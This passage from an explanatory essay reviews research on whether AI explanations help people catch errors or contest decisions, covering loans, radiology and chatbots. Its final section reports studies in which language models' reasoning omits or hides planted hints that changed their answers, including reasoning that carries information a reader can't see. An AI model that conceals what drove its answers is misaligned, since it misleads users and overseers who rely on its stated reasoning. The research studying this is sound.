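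Doctors who redrew the asthma graph would be in much the same position as these users, and Caruana and colleagues chose graphs over equations partly because some people are less comfortable with numbers. But a person who adjusts her own message sorter is the one affected if she gets it wrong, whereas a loan officer who raised the points for each year in a job would change the scores of all the bank's applicants. The bank would therefore have to test the edited table as if it were a new system.

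## Whether explanations help users catch errors

Some errors reach users because developers don't find every fault before release. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help users notice these errors. In a typical experiment, participants judge a series of cases, such as hotel reviews or X-rays, with advice from a system that is sometimes wrong. One group sees only the system's answers, another also sees explanations, and the researchers compare how often each group is right.

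### The pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI system did alone and how well they did together. Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

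*g* = (average result together − average result of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely results vary between participants. If it is 10 percentage points, the average *g* of −0.23 across all the experiments means that people and the system together scored 2.3 points lower than whichever was better alone. People did better with the system than without it (*g* = 0.64), but on average it would have been better still to use only the stronger of the two.

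Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and neither did showing people how confident the system was. Whether people or the system were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, a system that classified birds with 73% accuracy helped people who scored 81% alone to reach 90%. Another system, also 73% accurate, helped people detect fake hotel reviews, raising their score from 55% to 69%, which was still below the system's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the system.

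An average of no effect can combine benefits in some experiments with harm in others. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 studies and found that only 10 gave outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after each case. The typical participant judged 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which ones they had got wrong.

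In studies that gave people explanations but no feedback, the effect size (*g*) was −0.31, with a plausible range from −0.48 to −0.11. In studies that gave them both, it was 0.30, but the range was −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. That estimate also used only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations alone. Where people had no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

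Feedback could plausibly have this effect, because someone who learns after each case whether the system was right can work out what its explanations tend to look like when it is wrong. But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks or better explanations. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other feature of the studies, and the effects kept the same direction. They still call for experiments that vary the feedback.

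Many users get little feedback at work. Our loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted.

Most of these studies predate today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. As in the earlier studies, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone.

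That improvement may have come from people copying a better system more often rather than catching more errors. The researchers report no matching link between explanations and doing better than both the person alone and the system alone, but they could make this comparison for only 171 of their 1,955 results. They also warn that experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways too. To find out what explanations do, we need experiments that measure people's responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

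### Puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with university students. The first two used visual puzzles in which the solver chooses which of eight panels completes the pattern in a grid of shapes with one panel missing.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the answer. The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

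| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but did not raise their confidence. Reading the explanation then raised only their confidence. When the AI was wrong, the students were right in 33.7% of cases both before and after reading the explanation. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

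In the second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten hard puzzles. Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students with no help scored 24.6%, and those who saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Also showing them a written explanation, a heat map or the probability the AI assigned to each option made no significant difference.

The third experiment gave 80 other students logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test, and again used an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw the language model's explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer.

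The accuracy formula from earlier shows where the gain came from. With a system that is 60% accurate, it becomes

accuracy together = 0.6 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.4 × (error recovery)

| Task and help | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
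| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Out of every 100 LSAT answers, students got 24 more right when they saw the model's explanations than when they saw only its answers. About 16 of those came from accepting correct answers they would otherwise have rejected, and only 8 came from correcting the model's mistakes. Even with the explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

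The result also depends on the AI's low accuracy. Students with explanations beat the AI by 12.5 points because they corrected 19 errors in every 100 questions and changed only about 6 right answers to wrong ones. If they had accepted right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates with a 90% accurate system, they would have scored 85%, worse than the system alone. They would have broken even with a system that was about 81% accurate.

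Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations worked on the LSAT questions but not the visual puzzles because an LSAT question is an argument in words, so a reader can compare it with a written explanation line by line. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. The number of options may also matter, since someone who rejects a wrong answer to a puzzle still has seven others to choose from, while an LSAT question has only a few. But the experiments also used different AI models, whose explanations may have differed in quality, so we can't tell which of these differences was responsible.

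Probabilities were no more reliable as a remedy. On the puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, which gave students a hint of its uncertainty, but on the LSAT questions it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

### Chatbot answers with and without sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, to which they didn't know the answers, along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave details supporting the answer. The researchers produced them by asking ChatGPT why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

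Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the question right. The last column below averages the results for right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
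| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

Sources gave the best overall result here, but only because half of Theta's answers were wrong. If people had responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would have got about 72% of questions right with explanations and 69% with sources. The two would do equally well if the chatbot were right about 75% of the time. Above that, explanations help more by persuading people to accept right answers than they harm by persuading them to accept wrong ones. Someone who mainly worries about the rare wrong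 answer, such as one about a drug, would still prefer sources.

Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta gave sources but was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every source a chatbot cites.

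Some explanations contained evidence that the answer was wrong. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is a share of about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 78% when there was no explanation, and 83% when the explanation was consistent, so a consistent explanation was worse than none. However, Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

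### Radiologists

Doctors know far more about their cases than most people know about the population of Brazil, so they might be better at spotting a bad explanation. The results of two studies published in 2026 seem to conflict on this.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

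Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy compared with working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong.

However, the formats also changed how often GPT-4 was right. Its diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% when it listed five possible diagnoses, counting only the first. Radiologists accepted about nine in ten of its correct diagnoses, so the five extra correct diagnoses per 100 cases from step-by-step reasoning, compared with a plain diagnosis, could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

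Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The step-by-step group still did better after they controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. But they found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They note that this second test excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

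The best evidence on catching errors is how radiologists responded when GPT-4's diagnosis and its reasons were both wrong. They followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain format, and 80% with the list of five possibilities, perhaps because a list of five makes people less likely to think of a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than the list, but it didn't help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses more often than the plain format did. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

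The second study comes from Seoul National University Hospital and appeared in the journal *Radiology* in August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, 10 readers evaluated 100 chest-imaging cases with help from a language model. One model, GPT-5, worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right in 76% of cases. The other, GPT-4o, worked from the images and was right in 27%. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers judged every case without help before the researchers assigned the models at random.

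The researchers rated the quality of the rationale given with each suggestion. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds multiplied by 0.79) but more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds multiplied by 1.71). For example, if readers would otherwise accept half of the incorrect suggestions, they would accept 63% with better rationales.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and supported it with a detailed description of the scan that the researchers scored 4 out of 5. The correct diagnosis was a different kind of tumour, but four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, three of the five readers first chose the wrong diagnosis on their own. The model then correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with an excellent rationale, and all five chose the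 correct diagnosis.

Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, with odds 0.54 times as high. RT Medical quotes the researchers as saying that "explainability benefits those able to critically appraise it". The study was small, and its cases came from a teaching platform, so they were probably harder than a hospital's usual work. It also compared better rationales with worse ones, so it can't show how readers would have done without a rationale.

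In both studies, good reasoning led doctors to accept more correct suggestions but did not clearly help them reject wrong ones, so the studies disagree less than they first appear to.

An earlier experiment did include cases without explanations. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice from a system that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone for a quarter of the X-rays, and with a written explanation, a heat map or both for the rest.

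Over all the cases, none of these types of explanation made a significant difference. When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They did worst when wrong advice came with an explanation that contained mostly true statements. A written explanation of that kind made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system than no explanation did. They could check the statements, find them correct and still be misled, because true statements about an X-ray don't necessarily support the diagnosis.

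### What the successes have in common

Explanations helped most when users could compare them with something they could judge themselves. LSAT students had the original argument in front of them, and some of Theta's users could follow a link or see that two numbers contradicted the answer. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. The Seoul study suggests that the user's knowledge also matters, because a specialist may recognise a flaw in a rationale that a less experienced reader accepts.

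The theory doesn't explain every result. With experts' explanations of the same LSAT questions, accuracy was only 55.5%, 17 points lower than with the language model's explanations. Students rated the model's explanations as clearer, which may account for part of the difference. On the visual puzzles, a written explanation didn't help, although in principle it could have been checkable too.

An explanation also can't help people who don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option. Among those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Overall, participants spent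 less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

Participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's advice and 72.3% afterwards, and those who took longer did no better, so they weren't simply careless. But their final accuracy was slightly below the AI's own, which was about 73%, so they could have done as well by copying its advice.

Participants also spent about half as long on the advice when it agreed with their first choice. Everyone who saw the hidden instruction had already chosen the same answer as the AI. It is reasonable to skip an explanation of something you already believe, but this makes people least likely to read one when they and the system have made the same mistake. Spillner and colleagues gave no feedback after each case, so participants could not discover such mistakes and read more carefully next time.

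### Why trust is a poor measure

Companies often justify explanations by saying that explanations increase trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, distinguishes three things that researchers often confuse. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

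Measuring how much people trust a system or how often they follow it isn't enough to show whether explanations help them catch errors. People can trust a system wrongly, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Theta's users agreed with 72.7% of its answers without sources and 70.8% of its answers with sources, counting both right and wrong answers. Although these rates are almost the same, people who saw sources got 8 percentage points more of the questions right because they agreed with different answers.

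People's feelings about explanations are an even weaker guide to whether the explanations help them catch errors. The doctors and students in the chest X-ray experiment liked written explanations best and rated them most useful, although these were the ones that made them accept more wrong advice. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, when both gave equally accurate advice. Theta's explanations raised people's confidence in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale.

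Users' ratings of explanations sometimes match how much the explanations help them. On the LSAT questions, the explanations that students rated highest for understanding and clarity also helped them most. But their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the model's explanations, the experts' explanations and the probabilities, although accuracy ranged from 72.5% down to 47%.

A hospital that wants to know whether explanations make a system safer could give its radiologists past cases with known diagnoses, include some wrong system outputs, and compare how many of those errors they correct with and without explanations. Few researchers have run such tests with professionals. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices.

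## Whether an explanation lets someone contest a decision

The students and radiologists in those experiments could reject an output they thought was wrong. A loan applicant who has been refused has to convince the bank instead that it made a mistake, so an explanation helps her contest the refusal only if it leads her to evidence the bank should accept.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual explanations don't provide the evidence a person needs to contest a decision. They note that researchers have worked far more on recourse, in which a rejected loan applicant changes her circumstances to get approved, than on contestation, in which she argues that she would repay the loan in her current circumstances.

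### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards, because people settle most disputes by negotiation without going to court. In their terms, a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay makes a normatively incorrect decision if it refuses someone who would have repaid.

The bank can't know who will repay, so it has to accept some risk. Suppose it lends to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. The correct decision, given the facts it considers, is then

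approve if *p*(*x*) > 0.8

where *x* stands for the applicant's facts and *p*(*x*) for the true probability that someone with those facts will repay. A decision that breaks this rule is epistemically incorrect, which means that it misjudges what the facts support. A refusal can follow the rule and still be normatively incorrect. If 75% of people with certain facts would repay, the bank should refuse them all by its own rule, although three in four of them would have repaid.

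In practice, the bank has only a model's estimate of the probability and the facts in its files, and either may be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues also define two weaker faults, which concern people whose facts are close to the applicant's. The table shows what evidence they think can establish each fault. The table includes Anchors, a method that looks for a short rule, such as "a missed payment and less than three years in the job", under which the model almost always gives the same output.

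| Fault | What it means for a refused applicant | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively incorrect | She would have repaid | Facts the bank overlooked |
| Epistemically incorrect | Her facts support approval | Wrong data in her file, or equally good models that disagree |
| Wrong decision somewhere nearby | The model misjudges someone like her | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
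| Wrong estimate somewhere nearby | The model's probability is off for someone like her | LIME weights that conflict with a sound intuition |

Only the top two faults give the bank a reason to reverse its decision.

### Why an error nearby isn't enough

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on records of 1,000 German borrowers and found the refused applicant who had come closest to approval. This applicant had asked for 1,344 and would have got the loan by asking for 1,382. That conflicts with two sensible rules of thumb, that nearly identical people should get the same decision and that asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower. LIME also showed this oddity, because it gave loan size a positive weight.

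The model was right in 68% of test cases, worse than the roughly 70% it would have reached by approving everyone. Still, the fact that it approved one person and refused someone nearly identical doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. If both should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval.

In an example adapted from theirs, a bank lends to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but its model doubles every probability below 50%. The model gives an applicant with a 20% chance an estimate of 40%, so the bank refuses her. She learns from a counterfactual that someone very similar, with a 26% chance, would get an estimate of 52% and a loan. Her complaint is sound, but the bank should respond by refusing the other person too, since both have less than a 50% chance of repaying.

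LIME has the same limitation. Suppose that, among applicants whose true chance of repaying is above 50%, the model's estimate falls as that chance rises, so that applicants with a 60% chance get an estimate of 80% and those with a 70% chance get an estimate of 60%. LIME would correctly show that better facts lower the estimate. The model's behavior is absurd, but the bank would still be right to lend to both groups.

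Their argument about Anchors is less convincing. Suppose that, under a sound rule, anyone with ample savings should get a loan, but an Anchors rule shows that the model refuses everyone who wants to borrow for more than 31 months. If the sound rule covers the applicant herself, the model is wrong to refuse her, but in their counterexample the sound rule covers only people similar to her. Still, an applicant covered by such a rule could cite it without knowing anything about the model.

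### Evidence that should change the bank's mind

Suppose our applicant never missed a payment, and the bank took that entry from the record of someone with the same name. Her correct score on the original points table is 70, above the 60 she needs. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with an income of €35,000, the explanation is true but hides the error, and she may spend a year looking for better pay. If the bank shows her the data it used, she can see the mistake at once.

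Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is correct and the true facts would reverse its decision, the original decision was epistemically incorrect. A bank could deny this only by doubting its own model. The applicant also has to show that correcting the error changes the result. If the bank had understated her income by only €1,000, her true score would be 56 and she still wouldn't qualify. With a points table, she can calculate this herself. For a neural network, Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people try a limited number of alternative inputs.

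The reasons in a US lender's letter would probably have exposed the false entry too. But if the letter gave "income" as a reason without the figure, she wouldn't learn from it that the bank had recorded the wrong income.

Even if the file is accurate, it may leave out something important. Our applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, just as a student accused of cheating might have early drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions based on more facts are, on average, at least as accurate, provided that the probabilities are perfect in both cases. But the bank's model can't take the contract into account, so the applicant has to persuade an officer that it matters. Applicants will also mention only the facts that help them, and some will argue better than others.

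Their other kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the seed for its random numbers, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but treat individuals differently. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, of which 30 would approve our applicant and 70 would refuse her. Whichever decision her facts support, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. In general,

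chance that a randomly chosen model misjudges her ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

This is weaker evidence than a false entry in her file. The 30% describes the bank's way of choosing a model, and doesn't mean this refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If her facts support refusal, the refusal was correct whatever the other models would have done. The disagreement gives the bank a good reason to review the decision, but Freiesleben and colleagues don't say how much disagreement should reverse it. Agreement doesn't prove the models are right either. A hundred models trained on the pneumonia records might all have rated asthma patients as low-risk.

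Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to these kinds of evidence. The claim is strongest for the data, since the Court of Justice held in CK's case that she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. Extending the right to predictive multiplicity is their own interpretation. They acknowledge that training extra models, protecting trade secrets and answering applicants would cost money, but they question whether a company that can't help people contest a decision should automate it at all.

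### What is enough for a review

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a lower standard. Under this standard, information makes a decision contestable if it reveals a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. The German applicant who should have asked for more money would then have a good case for a review.

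Counterfactuals are also more useful for contesting discrimination, a topic Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience. The employer would also have hired him if he were white. The first counterfactual offers Kenji recourse because he can get another year of experience, while the second gives him grounds to contest the decision because his race should never have counted. An employer that can choose which counterfactual to tell him has an obvious incentive to mention only the experience.

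Checking for discrimination can require many counterfactuals. Being white or being a man might not have helped an applicant on its own, but being a white man might have. With *n* characteristics that each have two possible values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 other combinations to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

An explanation can also help people see which overlooked fact to bring up. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's system predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you weren't vegan, your predicted risk would not be high" shows him which assumption to challenge, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong. He can challenge it only if he knows enough about iron, fatigue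 and his own illness.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask a system several questions of their own, with help from case workers who know the law, the subject and the system. Kyle Behm, for instance, knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. A case worker could have suggested asking whether a better test result would have got him an interview. Short public documents about the model could also help people decide what to ask.

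The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data. People could also use the answers to game the system, and those who are already well off would probably be best at it. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this risk is acceptable.

Asking questions also doesn't replace seeing the data. Our applicant could ask whether the bank would have approved her without the missed payment, but she probably wouldn't think to ask unless she knew the bank had recorded one. Huang and Grote agree that a bank can deal with such errors more easily by asking people to confirm their records.

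An explanation doesn't help someone contest a decision if nobody has to respond to the complaint. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), which draws on a systematic literature review, points out that research on explanations hasn't produced usable procedures for disputes or a numerical measure of how contestable a system is.

### Reasons instead of mechanisms

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that refused applicants need a justification more than a technical explanation. Researchers developed methods such as LIME and SHAP largely for developers. Górski says that when banks pass the results on to customers, they create a "regulatory fiction" in which the banks formally comply with the law but customers learn nothing they can use. Górski cites earlier experiments in which lawyers saw texts with highlights on the passages that had most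 influenced an AI system. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlights because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. Judges, for example, have to defend their rulings with reasons, and a judge who relies on an expert can't just say that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that refuses credit shouldn't just cite a credit score either. It should set out the facts, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and the argument from these to the refusal.

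That would give our applicant something to dispute. But a justification doesn't have to describe how the system reached its output, so it can be useless for contesting the decision. Suppose the bank justifies refusing her by saying that her income is too low, when the false missed payment took 15 points off her score. She could show that most people with her income repay their loans, win the argument and still have a score of 55. The facts in the justification therefore have to be the ones that affected the score.

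Górski partly allows for this, since bank staff could use technical methods to find out what the system did and then explain the results in a way customers can act on. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise want people to be told both how a model weighs its inputs and what purpose and values guide its use. They distinguish that purpose and those values from reasons that someone generates afterwards to rationalise a single decision.

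### When explanations lead to fewer appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI and decided against them. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 for those told how the AI worked and 4.33 for those told how it had reached its recommendation.

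The researchers see this as good news for courts. They found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected by the court. This may meet a real need. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two benefits of being able to contest a decision: correcting errors and respecting people's dignity. An explanation might make people feel respected enough that they no longer want to appeal.

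But an explanation may discourage people who ought to appeal. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly. If explanations dissuade only some of the other 900 from appealing, courts save time and nobody with a good case gives up. If they discourage everyone equally, more of the 100 errors will stand. A good explanation should make people more likely to appeal when the decision was wrong, as our applicant would be if she learned about the false missed payment.

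The results give some reason to worry, because a general account of how an AI system works can't reveal a mistake in someone's own case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an account of the recommendation did (0.93). The general account may have corrected exaggerated fears about the AI. But it could equally have reassured someone whose case the court had got wrong, just as the chatbot Theta's explanations made people agree more with its wrong answers.

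The press release doesn't report separate results for correct and incorrect rulings, and the participants had no case of their own at stake. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the UK, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected people whose own legal problems had gone through them. To learn whether explanations discourage people from appealing against wrong decisions, researchers could give explanations to a random half of people who receive real decisions, have independent experts review all the decisions, and compare how many people in each half appealed against the wrong ones.

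## Whether a language model's account of itself is true

An applicant refused by a bank needs the bank's real reasons. If the bank decided with a points table, she can see them in the points that make up her score. A language model gives its reasons in text it generates, either as a chain of thought before the answer or as an explanation afterwards, and that text can be a sound argument for an answer the model reached in another way.

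Suppose the bank asks a language model whether to lend to our applicant, and her file contains a note from the branch manager saying "I'd turn this one down". The model recommends refusal and writes that her income is modest and she has missed a payment. Both statements are true and count against her. But if the model recommends approval once someone deletes the note, then the note changed the recommendation and the model's written reasons omitted it.

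### Planting a hint

Researchers test language models with the same comparison. They ask a model a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning discloses the hint ÷ all switched answers

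Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they tried to influence the models' answers by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or arranging worked examples so that the right answer's position followed a pattern. The answers shifted, but the models' reasoning never mentioned these influences.

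In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not evidence of completeness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier research in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, even though a hint had influenced its answer.

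Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was correct, and another was that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning showed the answer's dependence on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for telltale words such as "professor". The table shows five of the models.

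| Model | Reasoning discloses reliance on the hint | Telltale words in the reasoning | Telltale words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate was almost twice what Anthropic had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. When the professor's opinion changed an answer, a method that relied mainly on keywords classified 97.3% of the reasoning as faithful, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only 53.9% as faithful. A model can mention the professor and then reason at length to the professor's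 answer as if independently.

Across all 12 models, words that pointed to the hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B's final answers showed no sign of the hints. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though final answers may just be too short to include most of the reasoning. Either way, users who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint, and vendors often withhold the full reasoning.

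### What the test can miss

Some of the switched answers may have nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers to an identical question, so a single run proves little. In Young's results, moving the wrong answer to first place on the list switched 186 answers. If most of those switches were accidental, a similar number of the 650 switches that Young attributes to the hint about an earlier conversation could be accidental too. They could have lowered that hint's disclosure rate, which was the lowest at 35.5%, because a model can't disclose an influence that didn't exist.

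A model's stated reasoning can also be accurate but incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In our example, the applicant's income and missed payment may really have counted against her, with the manager's note deciding a close case. But she wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, and reasoning that omits the note doesn't explain that.

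Mayne and colleagues point out that as models improve, hints are less likely to mislead them, so researchers have fewer switched answers to examine. A model that ignores planted hints may still give a false account of how it weighs the facts of an ordinary case.

A hint also tests for only one kind of unfaithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds, each of which needs its own test.

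| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing helps the model compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation | Change or remove steps and see whether the answer suffers as expected |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse |

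They found that no leading developer publishes results for all three. The developers' published results are mixed. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. Anthropic keeps finding unfaithful reasoning in its audits, although less of it in its more powerful models.

Even when a model's written reasoning produces its answer, a later explanation may not reflect that reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted lines into models' reasoning, which reliably changed their answers. When asked to explain those answers, the models rarely mentioned the inserted lines. A user who asks a chatbot "why did you say that?" gets a new piece of writing, which may be less faithful to how the answer was produced than the reasoning that came before it.

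### How a penalty made reasoning less informative

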